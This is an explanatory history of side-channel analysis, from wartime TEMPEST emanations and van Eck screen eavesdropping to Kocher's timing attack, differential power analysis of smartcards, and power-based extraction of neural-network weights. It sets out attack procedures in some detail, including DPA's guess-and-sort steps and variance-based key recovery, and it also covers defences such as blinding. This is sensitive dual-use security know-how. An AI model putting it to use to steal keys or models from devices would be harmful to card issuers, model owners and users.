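# Side-channel analysis from 1990s smartcards to GPUs that run neural networks

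## What a side channel is and what attackers try to learn from it

Side-channel analysis is the recovery of secrets from the by-products of a computation. The time a chip takes to encrypt a message, the electric current it draws and the faint radio waves it gives off can all depend on its secret key. It became an open research field in the 1990s, when researchers used side channels to break the smartcards then on sale. They have since applied the same methods to car keys, security keys, shared servers and the chips that run neural networks.

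A side channel is any measurable by-product of a device's operation that carries information the designer did not mean to release. Examples in the *side channel* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, include execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations.

### The cipher and the device that runs it

A cipher scrambles a message under a secret key. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, an early paper by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues (1998), starts by observing that a cipher can be viewed either as a mathematical function or as a particular program or circuit that computes the function. Codebreakers had traditionally attacked the function. Such an attack works on every product that uses the cipher, but it can require an enormous amount of data. For example, an attacker who needs 2^40 known messages must collect just under nine terabytes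 encrypted under a single key. A side-channel attack works against only one implementation and exploits something that the mathematical description leaves out.

IDEA, one of the ciphers that Kelsey and colleagues attacked, appeared very strong against the standard mathematical attacks. It multiplies 16-bit numbers in an arithmetic where zero needs special treatment, and some programs skipped the multiplication when one of the numbers was zero, so those encryptions finished slightly sooner. The team confirmed the difference on a 486 PC with the code from PGP, an email encryption program. They then described how an attacker could sort the encrypted blocks into groups by their last 16 bits, find the group with the lowest average time, and use it to work out part of the key. A program that always carried out the multiplication, in constant time, would compute the same cipher without this leak.

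Fault attacks also target the implementation, but they work by disturbing the device. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) describes an inexpensive method in which the attacker speeds up the clock signal for a fraction of a cycle, so that parts of the chip read their inputs before the new values have arrived. The processor then executes a wrong instruction, and if the right one would have rejected a failed login, the attacker gains access. Faults can also reveal keys. *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) shows that one erroneous signature is enough to break implementations of the public-key system RSA that use a common shortcut, the Chinese remainder theorem.

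*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) counts fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack, whereas *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, uses the term only for passive observation of a device that runs normally. The narrower sense is more useful because the two kinds of attack call for different defences. Mohammadi and colleagues note that interference often leaves signs a defender can detect; passive measurement seldom does. Passive attackers can also work from a distance. Some put a probe on the chip, but others run a program on the same processor as the victim and watch how the two compete for shared parts such as the cache, a small fast memory.

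### Why chips leak

Almost all modern chips use a circuit technology called CMOS. A CMOS gate draws hardly any current while its output stays the same. When the output changes, two transistors briefly conduct at once and short-circuit the supply, and more current flows to charge or discharge the wires that the gate drives. Power consumption therefore rises with the amount of switching, and the moving charge also produces electromagnetic radiation.

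The number of transistors that switch depends on the operation, since an addition uses different circuits from a memory access. It also depends on the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of adding two bytes: more transistors may switch for A7 plus B9 than for 01 plus 00. These values are in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits.

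To see this on a real card, they placed a resistor in its ground line and used an oscilloscope to record the voltage 100 million times a second. A series of measurements recorded while a device performs an operation is called a trace. The card was running AES, the standard cipher, which scrambles its input in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. The ten rounds are visible to the naked eye in a trace of about 3 milliseconds.

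The influence of the data is much fainter. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 encryptions of random messages and examined the readings from the moment the card computed one particular byte. They sorted the traces by the lowest bit of that byte. On the recorder's scale of 0 to 255, the readings averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Single readings scattered by about 10 units around either average, twice the gap between them, so one reading is almost useless for determining the bit. But the average of 2,000 readings is uncertain by only about a quarter of a unit, so the five-unit gap is unmistakable. Differential power analysis, published in the late 1990s, uses this kind of averaging to test guesses about the key.

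### Predicting what a value will leak

Such a test needs a prediction: if the guess is right, how strongly should the device leak at this moment? A formula that supplies the prediction is a leakage model, and the usual ones just count bits. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of its bits that are 1. A7 in binary is 10100111, so its Hamming weight is 5. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. B9 is 10111001, and a chip that overwrites A7 with B9 flips four bits, a Hamming distance of 4. (B9 also has weight 5. A device that leaked only the Hamming weight would give the same reading for both bytes.)

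Whether power consumption follows the Hamming distance or the Hamming weight depends on the hardware. Lejla Batina, a cryptographer at Radboud University, gives an example of each in her lecture slides, *Side-channel analysis of cryptographic implementations* (2023). When a new result overwrites an old one in a storage register, the power follows the Hamming distance between the two. A bus, the bundle of wires that carries data around the chip, often returns to all zeros before each transfer, in which case the number of flipped bits is the Hamming weight of the new value.

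Brier, Clavier and Olivier (2004), in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, cover both with one formula:

$$W = a \cdot H(D \oplus R) + b$$

*W* is the power consumed, *D* is the new value and *R* is the value it replaces. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and *H* counts the 1s. The factor *a* is the power consumed by one flipped bit, and *b* is the remaining power, including noise. When *R* is zero, *H*(*D* ⊕ *R*) is the Hamming weight of *D*. On the smartcards of the 1990s, *a* was large. Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at 0.5 to 1 milliampere for each bus line, so going from A7 to B9 would briefly add about 2 to 4 milliamperes to the card's current.

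The formula is crude because it assumes that all bits use the same amount of power and that a change from 0 to 1 uses as much as the reverse. In the experiment with 4,000 traces, a 1 coincided with lower power consumption than a 0, which is possible because designers and their software place inverters in the circuit. These inaccuracies matter little to an attacker as long as predictions and measurements correlate enough to detect statistically. A more basic limit is that many values have the same Hamming weight. Of the 256 possible bytes, 70 have a Hamming weight of 4, so even a noiseless measurement usually leaves many candidates, and the attacker needs traces with different inputs to separate them.

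### One byte at a time

A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. An attacker also cannot work out the key step by step from the encrypted output, because a guess with fifteen of its sixteen bytes correct produces output that looks just as random as a guess with none correct.

Early in the computation, AES processes each byte separately. It combines each message byte *X* with one key byte *K* by exclusive-or, then looks up the result in a fixed table, the S-box. The value from the table, S[*X* ⊕ *K*], is an intermediate value, which the device computes on the way to the output. It depends only on *X*, which the attacker knows, and on one byte of the secret key.

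Suppose the message byte is 00 and the key byte is 67, again in hexadecimal. The S-box replaces 67 with 85, which has three 1 bits. An attacker who wrongly guesses 66 will expect the value 33, which has four 1 bits. One message reveals little about which guess is right, since noise can hide the difference and many other wrong guesses also predict three. Over many messages, though, the predictions from the right guess match the measurements better than those from wrong guesses.

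One byte has 256 possible values, so guessing the 16-byte key one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. The attacker doesn't need new traces for each byte, because one set of recordings contains the leakage of all sixteen. This approach is called divide and conquer, and *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) names it as an advantage of side-channel analysis over traditional codebreaking. Because the guessing is trivial, nearly all the effort goes into getting enough good measurements.

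### Smartcards and the people who hold them

A smartcard is a plastic card with a single chip containing a processor and memory. It has no screen or keyboard, and it draws its power from the terminal that reads it. Bank cards are the most familiar kind. EMVCo (2023), the payment industry's chip-card standards body, counted 12.8 billion of them in circulation at the end of 2022. EMVCo's *Deployment Statistics* reports that chips accounted for 97% of card-based transactions worldwide as of the last quarter of 2025.

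A smartcard is unusual among computers because the person carrying it may have no right to its contents. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, distinguish the cardholder from the data owner. If a card stores electronic cash, the data belong to the bank, and a customer who could change the balance could create money. A building pass may hold a secret number that its bearer could use to make more passes. A cardholder who attacks the card can take it into a laboratory, run any experiment on it, and destroy a few other cards to learn how they work. The attacker also supplies the card's power and clock signal, which makes clean measurements easier. Larger security devices can carry batteries, filters and shielding, but a card has little room for them.

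This first mattered in pay-television. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from around 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor that European broadcasters used, and sold cloned cards that decrypted the channels without a subscription. They often began by dissolving the chip's package in acid and touching the bare circuit with needles, which takes hours or weeks. What they learned helped them develop attacks that leave the card intact and, once prepared, usually take seconds on another card of the same type. A cardholder who isn't the attacker might never notice that someone had copied the keys.

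Companies that sell devices with built-in artificial intelligence are now in the same position as the broadcasters. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of smart cameras, drones and autonomous vehicles, which carry valuable trained models and stay with customers whom the manufacturer has no particular reason to trust.

### Neural networks and their secrets

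A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that it learned from examples. It consists of layers. The first layer receives the input, say the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and every layer passes its results to the next, until the last one produces an answer such as a score for "dog". The basic unit inside a layer is the neuron, which Batina and colleagues write as

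$$y = \text{Activation}\left(\sum (\text{weight} \cdot \text{input}) + \text{bias}\right)$$

The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A chip typically keeps a running total as it does this. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the total goes from 1.0 to 0.7 to 1.3, and a bias of −0.1 brings it to 1.2. The chip then applies an activation function to the total. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so this neuron's output is 1.2.

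In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for each input. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the picture and reuses the same weights at every position. A network's architecture is the number, types, sizes and connections of its layers. Training is the long and expensive process that sets the weights. Inference runs the trained network on a new input. It suits a side-channel attacker well because the weights stay the same from one run to the next, as a key does, while the inputs vary.

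Horváth and colleagues distinguish three things that an attacker may want from a deployed network: its architecture, which companies often keep secret; its weights, which they paid to train; and its inputs, such as a user's medical scan or typed question. Recovering the architecture, the weights, or a working approximation of the network counts as model extraction. In their example, a hospital employee fixes an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside. When an attacker recovers inputs, the victim is the user. In all the work they surveyed, attackers needed the architecture before they could recover the weights, so they either extracted it first or assumed they already had it. Attacks on inputs depended less on knowing the architecture or weights.

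Earlier researchers, as Qaiss and colleagues describe their approach, treated the model as a "cipher" and its secret weights as keys. A device running AES combines a known message byte with a secret key byte. Similarly, a device running the first layer of a neural network multiplies a known input *x* by a secret weight *w*, and an attacker can use the product as the intermediate value. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attack this multiplication on a small microcontroller. They choose *x*, compute the product that each candidate weight would give, and compare the leakage they expect from its bits with the power they measured.

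Divide and conquer also seems to work on neural networks, since an attacker can target one weight at a time, although a key has sixteen bytes and a network may have millions or billions of weights. The inputs to the deeper layers aren't visible outside the chip, so Batina and colleagues proposed working forwards from the first layer. Once the attacker has that layer's weights, he can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer.

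## From secret emanations to the first published timing attack, 1940s–1996

Academic researchers took up side channels in the 1990s, but governments had known since the Second World War that cipher machines leak information. They kept most of what they learned secret for decades.

### Cipher machines that broadcast their messages

During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with the 131-B2, a mixer from Bell Telephone. In its safest use, it combined each character of the message with a character from a tape of random key that operators used only once. No mathematical attack can break such a cipher if the tape is truly random and stays secret. In 1943, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. He examined the spikes and found he could read the message from them, according to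 *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text. In secret lectures on the history of American communications security, Boak (1973) names relays as a main source of such signals. The mixer used these switches, which electromagnets open and close, to form its characters, and a suitable antenna nearby could detect each relay as it moved.

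Bell proposed metal shielding, filters on the power and signal lines, and electrical noise to mask the leaked signal. But its modified mixer had to be enclosed so completely that heat built up inside and technicians could hardly reach the controls. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war, the people who knew about the problem went home and the files disappeared. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, when it read plain text from the same type of mixer about a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

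Government engineers then found that every other cipher machine they tested radiated. Some of the leaks resembled those later found in smartcards. In rotor machines, which encrypt by turning wired wheels, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of wheels in motion. The engineers also modified teletypewriters so that all the relays for a character operated at once and produced one spike instead of five. But the size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could use it to read the text. The size probably depended on the number of relays that moved, much as a chip's power consumption depends on the number of bits that flip.

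The best remedy came in late 1956 from the Navy's research laboratory, which ran the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Signals that could in theory have been exploited from half a mile away could no longer be detected beyond 20 feet. But Boak reports that almost all installations went into service without the full protection, because communications staff expected the low voltages to make their equipment less reliable. In 1958, a US military policy set a limit of 50 feet for detectable signals, and Canada and Britain adopted it a year later. In field tests, engineers read the output of an ordinary piece of office equipment, an automatic typewriter called the Flexowriter, from as far away as 3,200 feet.

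The NSA gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, and governments classified the test standards. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, writes in *Side Channels* (2020) that America and Britain also used the secrecy to keep spying on their European allies, giving them selective and incomplete advice.

France was one of those allies. In 1960 Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community, and its government wanted to know the French position. Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising emanations*, recounts the operation that followed, drawing on the memoirs of Peter Wright, then a scientist at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. After British codebreakers failed to break the French diplomatic cipher, MI5 and the signals agency GCHQ tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London and led the signal to a room in the nearby Hyde Park Hotel. The encrypted traffic carried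 a second, much fainter signal. The agencies built equipment to recover it and found that it was the unencrypted message, which had leaked through the cipher machine. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, Britain read the embassy's traffic this way until 1963.

### A computer screen on a television set

Published warnings that computers radiate go back at least to 1966, as Kuhn notes, but they gave no technical details. A wider public learned of the risk in 1985, when Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* how to reproduce the contents of a computer screen on an ordinary television.

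Monitors of the time drew their picture with an electron beam that swept across the screen line by line, while a video signal switched the beam on and off. The monitor amplified that signal to several hundred volts, so it usually dominated the broadband radiation. The radiation resembled a television broadcast, since a television drew its picture the same way. It lacked only the pulses that mark the start of each line and each picture, and without them the image drifts across the receiver's screen. Van Eck generated the pulses himself. The line frequency is the picture frequency multiplied by the number of lines, so he needed just one adjustable oscillator and a frequency divider, which together cost about $15.

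Van Eck obtained a clear picture from about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres if the monitor had a metal case. He estimated that a better antenna and a receiver tuned to the strongest frequencies would extend the range to about 1 kilometre, or 200 metres with a metal case. None of the monitors exceeded the proposed limits for radio interference, so meeting those limits would not stop a neighbour from reading the screen. The Dutch radio authority had already received several complaints from people whose televisions accidentally picked up information from a nearby travel agency. In February 1985 van Eck and the BBC tried the method in London from a van with a 10-metre mast. They worked in daylight with many people watching, and nobody asked what they were doing.

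The embassy story came out two years later in Wright's memoir, *Spycatcher*. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress the book and even public discussion of it, in a campaign that the CIA's *Review To Catch A Spy* (2025) dates to 1985–91.

In all these cases the leak was a more or less direct copy of the message, and a smartcard rarely leaks that much at once. The eavesdropper needed a good receiver and some skill, but did not have to work out a key.

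### What card makers and pirates knew

Well before academic researchers wrote about it, card makers knew that information could leak through a card's power line. According to Anderson, they knew this from the 1980s and patented various defences. The European Patent Office published one of these patents, *Integrated circuit for memorizing and confidentially processing information*, in 1992, but it goes back to a French application of June 1986. It concerns a card that checks an authorisation code and records wrong attempts in its memory. Writing to memory draws current, so a thief who measured the current could learn that a guess was wrong. The inventors therefore added a dummy memory cell that draws the same current when the guess is right.

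*Safety device against the unauthorized detection of protected data* (Fruhauf and Sourgen, 1990), a patent assigned to the chip maker SGS-Thomson, refers to the "fraudulent practice" of examining a chip's current while it reads or writes its memory. As a defence, the chip imitates the currents of real memory operations in a pseudo-random sequence, so a thief cannot tell which are genuine.

Anderson also writes that by the early 1990s pay-television hackers and some government agencies appear to have known that measuring a card's current could give them information. He names no cases, so this is weaker evidence than the patents. The patents concern codes and stored data, and their abstracts do not describe anyone using statistics to recover a cipher key. Still, the idea that a card's current could reveal secret information was not new when academics took it up. Anderson's earlier chapter,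 *Emission Security* (2008), calls the industry's defences of that period "somewhat primitive".

### Kocher's timing attack

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, an independent security consultant, announced on an internet mailing list that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages. Kocher's message, *Announce* (1995), came with a preliminary draft because he wanted to warn people before he finished his research. Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, who had helped invent the two public-key systems most at risk, had already seen the results, and the browser company Netscape had paid Kocher a $1,000 bug bounty. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996), appeared at the CRYPTO conference the next summer.

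RSA and Diffie–Hellman both rely on the same calculation. The device receives a number *y* and computes

$$R = y^x \bmod n$$

where *x* is the secret key, *n* is public, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The exponent *x* is hundreds of bits long, so the device cannot simply multiply *y* by itself *x* times. It goes through the bits of *x* from left to right instead. At each bit it multiplies its running result by *y* if the bit is 1, skips the multiplication if the bit is 0, and then squares the result before moving on. The table shows how this works for *y* = 5, *n* = 23 and the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary.

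| Bit of *x* | Multiply by 5 | Result mod 23 | Squared, mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 × 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0 | skipped | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 × 5 | 21 | not needed |

The answer is 21, which is indeed the remainder of 5^13 divided by 23.

Each 1 in the exponent requires an extra multiplication, so the total time reveals roughly how many 1s there are. Kocher shows that the leak goes further, because the time for each multiplication also depends slightly on the numbers involved, and the attacker can calculate those numbers as long as he knows *y* and the bits so far.

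Suppose the attacker knows the first two bits in the example. He can then work out that the device has reached 8 and that the next bit decides whether it computes 8 × 5. Suppose also that this multiplication is extremely slow on this device. If the whole calculation finishes quickly, the device must have skipped the multiplication, so the bit is 0. If many different messages would each cause a slow multiplication at this point, and the whole calculation is slow every time, the bit is probably 1. The attacker then reuses the same timings to find the next bit.

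The attacker needs many messages processed with the same exponent, and enough knowledge of the device's design to predict how long each multiplication takes. He does not have to choose the messages. He can listen to a network connection, record each *y* as it arrives and measure how long the reply takes.

### Why a correct guess lowers the variance

Real multiplications differ in time by only about a percent, and one slow step can't be picked out among hundreds of others. Kocher solved this by subtracting the predicted times from the measured ones and seeing how much variation remained.

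Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much a quantity varies. The variances of independent quantities add up, so a calculation with three independent steps, each with a variance of 1, has a total variance of 3. If the attacker guesses the first step correctly, he can predict its time for every message. Subtracting those predictions from the measured times removes that step's variation and leaves a variance of 2. If he guesses wrongly, his predictions are unrelated to the device's actual times, and subtracting them adds their own variance of 1, for a total of 4.

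In general, the measured time is

$$T = e + \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} t_i$$

where *w* is the number of bits in the exponent, *t* with index *i* is the time for one step, and *e* is measurement error and other overhead. An attacker who has guessed the first *b* bits correctly and subtracts their times leaves a variance of

$$\text{Var}(e) + (w-b)\,\text{Var}(t)$$

If only the first *c* of his *b* guesses are right, those *c* steps each lower the variance and the remaining *b* − *c* each raise it, which leaves

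$$\text{Var}(e) + (w+b-2c)\,\text{Var}(t)$$

(The printed paper has *w* − *b* + 2*c* in this formula, but that must be a slip, because it contradicts the explanation in the next sentence and the calculation that follows.)

If the attacker guesses a bit wrong, his running result no longer matches the device's, so all his later predictions are unrelated to the real times and the variance keeps increasing. He can therefore notice the mistake a few steps later and go back. Kocher suggests keeping a ranked list of likely candidates and always extending the best one. Wrong candidates tend to fall below the right one as the attack continues.

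He also estimated how many timings this takes. If measurement error is negligible and the attacker has *j* timings, the right guess leaves a smaller variance than the wrong one with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{j(b-c)}{2(w-b)}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the value in brackets. The probability rises with the number of timings and the number of steps since the first mistake, and falls with the number of steps still unknown, because variation in their durations hides the signal. The number of timings needed is therefore proportional to the length of the exponent.

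### The test on a Pentium

Kocher tested this with RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit from RSA Laboratories, on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. One multiplication took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. RSAREF handles two exponent bits at a time, so a 256-bit exponent takes 128 steps and about 352 multiplications and squarings. Over 5,000 runs, the full calculation averaged about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. A single step varies by only about 20 microseconds.

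For 250 timings, the formula gives a probability of 0.84 that the right first step leaves a smaller variance than a wrong one. To check this, Kocher divided the 5,000 runs into 20 groups of 250 and compared a right step with a wrong one at each of 127 positions. The right step won in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 0.885. (Twenty groups and 127 positions should make 2,540 trials. If that is the correct number, the rate is about 0.85, which is even closer to the prediction.)

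This is the success rate for a single comparison, and Kocher does not report recovering a complete exponent in this test. An attacker who had to get 127 such comparisons right in a row would succeed about once in five million attempts. The attacker would also have to choose among four candidates at each step, since two bits have four possible values.

But the attacker doesn't need to guess every step correctly the first time. By Kocher's formula, an attacker with 250 timings has a probability of about 0.98 of detecting an early mistake after going four steps down the wrong path. Collecting 1,000 timings instead would also raise the probability of getting the first step right to about 0.98, and later steps are easier because less unknown variation remains. Apart from wrong turns, the attacker does only four times as much computation as the victim. On these figures, a full attack looks feasible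 if the timings are as accurate as Kocher's, which came from the machine itself.

Many RSA programs were harder to attack because they used the Chinese remainder theorem. They calculated separately with *p* and *q*, the secret prime factors of *n*, so an attacker who didn't know *p* could not simulate the steps. Kocher proposed finding *p* directly. RSAREF took an average of 42.1 microseconds to reduce *y* modulo *p* when *y* was smaller than *p*, and 73.9 when it was larger. An attacker could send values of *y* close to *p*, use the timings to tell whether they were smaller or larger than *p*, and so narrow the range containing *p*. Kocher described this attack as theoretical, but other researchers later used a related method to time web servers over a network.

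### Delay and blinding

The obvious defence is to make every calculation take the same time, but Kocher warns that this is difficult. Compilers rearrange code, some processor instructions vary in speed, and memory access takes longer when data is not in the cache. Performing every multiplication and discarding the unwanted results isn't enough, because the squarings still take different times for different values. A timer that delays each answer until a fixed moment may leave other signs of when the work ended, such as a change in power consumption.

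Random delays are easier to add but protect poorly. They don't depend on the key, so they average out over many measurements, and the number needed grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough to break a system whose running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, 100 times as much, raises the number to 100² × 1,000 = 10^7. That is probably more than most attackers could collect, but cryptographers normally expect a far larger margin, and users would have to wait several seconds for every operation.

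Kocher preferred to hide the input from the attacker, who must know *y* to make each prediction. The device first multiplies *y* by a secret random number, so the attacker no longer knows what it is exponentiating. David Chaum had devised this technique, called blinding, in the early 1980s to let someone sign a message without seeing it.

In RSA, the device picks a random number *v* and finds its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *v* modulo *n*. It raises the inverse to the public exponent and multiplies the message *y* by the result. It then raises the product to the secret exponent, which undoes the public one and leaves the inverse of *v* as an extra factor in the answer. Multiplying by *v* removes that factor. With *n* = 33, public exponent 3, secret exponent 7 and *y* = 4, the correct answer is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. If *v* is 2, its inverse is 17, and 17^3 mod 33 is 29.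 The device computes 4 × 29 mod 33 = 17, raises 17 to the seventh power modulo 33 to get 8, and multiplies by 2 to get 16. An attacker who knows only that the message was 4 would predict times for the wrong numbers at every step.

Generating a new random pair for each operation is slow because it requires calculating an inverse, but reusing the same pair would give the attacker something to analyse. Kocher's remedy is to square both numbers in the pair before each use, which preserves the relation between them and takes little computation. Even with blinding, an attacker can measure the average running time, which reveals the approximate number of 1s in the exponent. To hide that too, the device can add a random multiple of φ(*n*), a number calculated from the prime factors of *n*, to the exponent. This changes the exponent's bits without changing the answer. Kocher thought it might also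 help against leaks through radiation and power consumption, since the device would work through different exponent bits each time.

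## Power analysis of smartcards, 1998–1999

Kocher's paper on timing attacks mentioned power consumption only in passing. He began to measure it in about 1997. His consulting firm, Cryptography Research, reviewed security products, including smartcards, for their makers, often just before the products went on sale. Kocher had no equipment for opening chips, so he looked for more general attacks. In Yost's *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (2023), Kocher recalls buying the cheapest oscilloscope in an electronics shop. Its screen was so dim that he could read it only in the dark, but he could see that a card's power consumption revealed information about the computation.

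According to Stanford Magazine's *The Sheriff of Cyber City* (2011), Kocher and his then only employee worked out a chip's security code within weeks, using less than $300 of equipment. For comparison, *Mondex*, an account of an electronic-cash card's early problems, includes an estimate from before the attack became public that a specialised firm would need two to four weeks and about $100,000 to break the card.

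Kocher did not know whom to warn. Many companies made the chips, others issued the cards, and governments presumably used the same hardware. If he told everyone who ought to know, the news would leak. SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005) reports that he demonstrated the attack privately to Visa, Mondex and others. Then, on 6 June 1998, the *Australian Financial Review* wrote of a "ruinous security problem" that affected millions of cards in mobile phones. Kocher thought a capable reader could work out the attack from the article, so he decided to publish.

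In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher (1998) used an internet mailing list to announce power analysis attacks on smartcards. He and his colleagues Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun had tried the attacks on a large number of cards and found every one vulnerable. The formal paper of the same name (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) appeared at the CRYPTO conference the following year.

### Reading a single trace

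The attacker puts a small resistor, of about 50 ohms, in the card's power or ground line to measure its current. In 1999, a digitiser that could take 20 million voltage readings a second and send them to a PC cost less than $400. Even at 5 million readings a second, an operation that lasts one millisecond produces a trace of 5,000 points.

Simple power analysis (SPA) means reading secrets or operations directly from one or a few such traces. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on DES, a US government encryption standard from 1977 that was still widely used. DES has a 56-bit key and scrambles each block of data in 16 similar rounds, all of which are visible in their trace from a typical smartcard. A closer view shows the card rotating its two key registers by one place in round 2 and two places in round 3. They then zoomed in further to compare two stretches of seven clock cycles, one in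 which the processor jumped to another part of its program and one in which it did not. The two traces visibly differ at the sixth cycle.

Such jumps are dangerous when whether they happen depends on the key. A program that rotates a key register often checks the bit shifted off one end and takes a different path if it must put a 1 back at the other end. An attacker who can see which path the card took learns that bit. RSA programs that skip the multiplication for each 0 in the secret exponent can leak in a similar way. For the exponent 1101, the card would multiply, square, multiply, square, square and multiply. If multiplications and squarings look different in the trace, the two squarings in a row reveal the 0.

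Kocher and colleagues considered SPA fairly easy to prevent. Programmers can avoid using secrets to choose which instructions run, although this sometimes makes the program much slower. The precaution is not always enough, because in some processors the power a single instruction uses varies strongly with the data.

Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan (1999), in *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*, showed how much an attacker could learn from that variation. Messerges and Dabbish worked at Motorola, and Sloan at the University of Illinois at Chicago. On a card that handles eight bits at a time, the height of the power pulse when the card reads a key byte can reveal the byte's Hamming weight. A DES key has eight bytes, each with seven key bits and a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s odd. Knowing the eight weights reduces the search from 2^56 keys to about 2^38 if the parity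 bits are absent, or 2^45 if they are present. (The parity bit helps the defender here because it leaves only four possible weights for each byte.)

According to Stanford Magazine, Kocher had also led the design of a machine for breaking DES by trying every key, and it tested 92 billion keys a second. At that rate, it would have needed about nine days to try all 2^56 keys, but only about six minutes to try 2^45 and three seconds to try 2^38.

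The weights of the key bytes alone would not break triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with a longer key. But the card also shifts the key as it works, and an attacker who can measure the weights of the key bytes after eight different shifts gets equations for the sums of different sets of key bits. Messerges and colleagues point out that these equations are enough to solve for all 56 bits of a DES key, and that triple DES would be vulnerable too.

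### Testing guesses on many traces

Simple power analysis (SPA) fails when noise hides the data's effect on power consumption. Differential power analysis (DPA) overcomes this by testing guesses about part of the key against many power traces.

DES divides its data into two 32-bit halves, L and R. Each round uses eight fixed tables called S-boxes. For each S-box, the card combines six bits from R with six key bits by exclusive-or and looks up the result in the table, which gives four bits. The card then combines the resulting 32 bits with L, again by exclusive-or, and swaps the two halves.

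An attacker who has the ciphertext can work backwards through the last round. The ciphertext contains R as it entered the S-boxes, and L after the card combined it with their output. If the attacker knew the output, he could undo the exclusive-or and find L as it was before the last round. To find one bit of L, he needs the output of only one S-box, which depends on six unknown key bits. Six bits have just 64 possible values, so he can try them all:

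1. Record the power consumption during many encryptions and keep the ciphertexts. In the example in Kocher's announcement, there are 1,000 encryptions with 100,000 readings each.
2. Choose an S-box and guess the six key bits that enter it.
3. For each ciphertext, use the guess to calculate one bit of L before the last round.
4. Sort the traces into two groups according to whether the calculated bit is 1 or 0.
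5. At each point in time, average the readings in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a differential trace.
6. Do the same for the other 63 guesses, and choose the guess whose differential trace has the largest spike.

If the guess is right, one group contains the encryptions in which the bit was 1 and the other contains those in which it was 0, so their average power traces differ whenever the card handles that bit. If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit matches the real one only about half the time, so the two groups are nearly random samples of the same traces and their averages are almost equal.

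Kocher and colleagues write the differential trace as

$$\Delta_D[j] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i\, T_i[j]}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i} - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (1-D_i)\, T_i[j]}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (1-D_i)}$$

*m* is the number of traces, *Tᵢ* is the *i*-th trace, and *j* is a point in time. *Dᵢ* is the bit that the attacker calculates for that trace from its ciphertext and the guessed key bits. The first fraction is the average of the traces where this bit is 1, and the second is the average where it is 0.

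Suppose an attacker has eight traces and looks at one moment in each. The card draws 11 units of power when the bit is 1 and 10 when it is 0.

| Encryption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Bit according to the right guess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit according to a wrong guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

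The right guess puts all the 11s in one group and all the 10s in the other, so the averages differ by 1. The wrong guess puts two 11s and two 10s in each group, so both averages are 10.5 and the difference is 0.

Eight traces would not be enough in practice, even without noise, because several of the 63 wrong guesses would probably produce a spike by chance. Of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight traces to the first group and the rest to the second, only 36 give a difference of zero, while 32 give a difference of half a unit in either direction.

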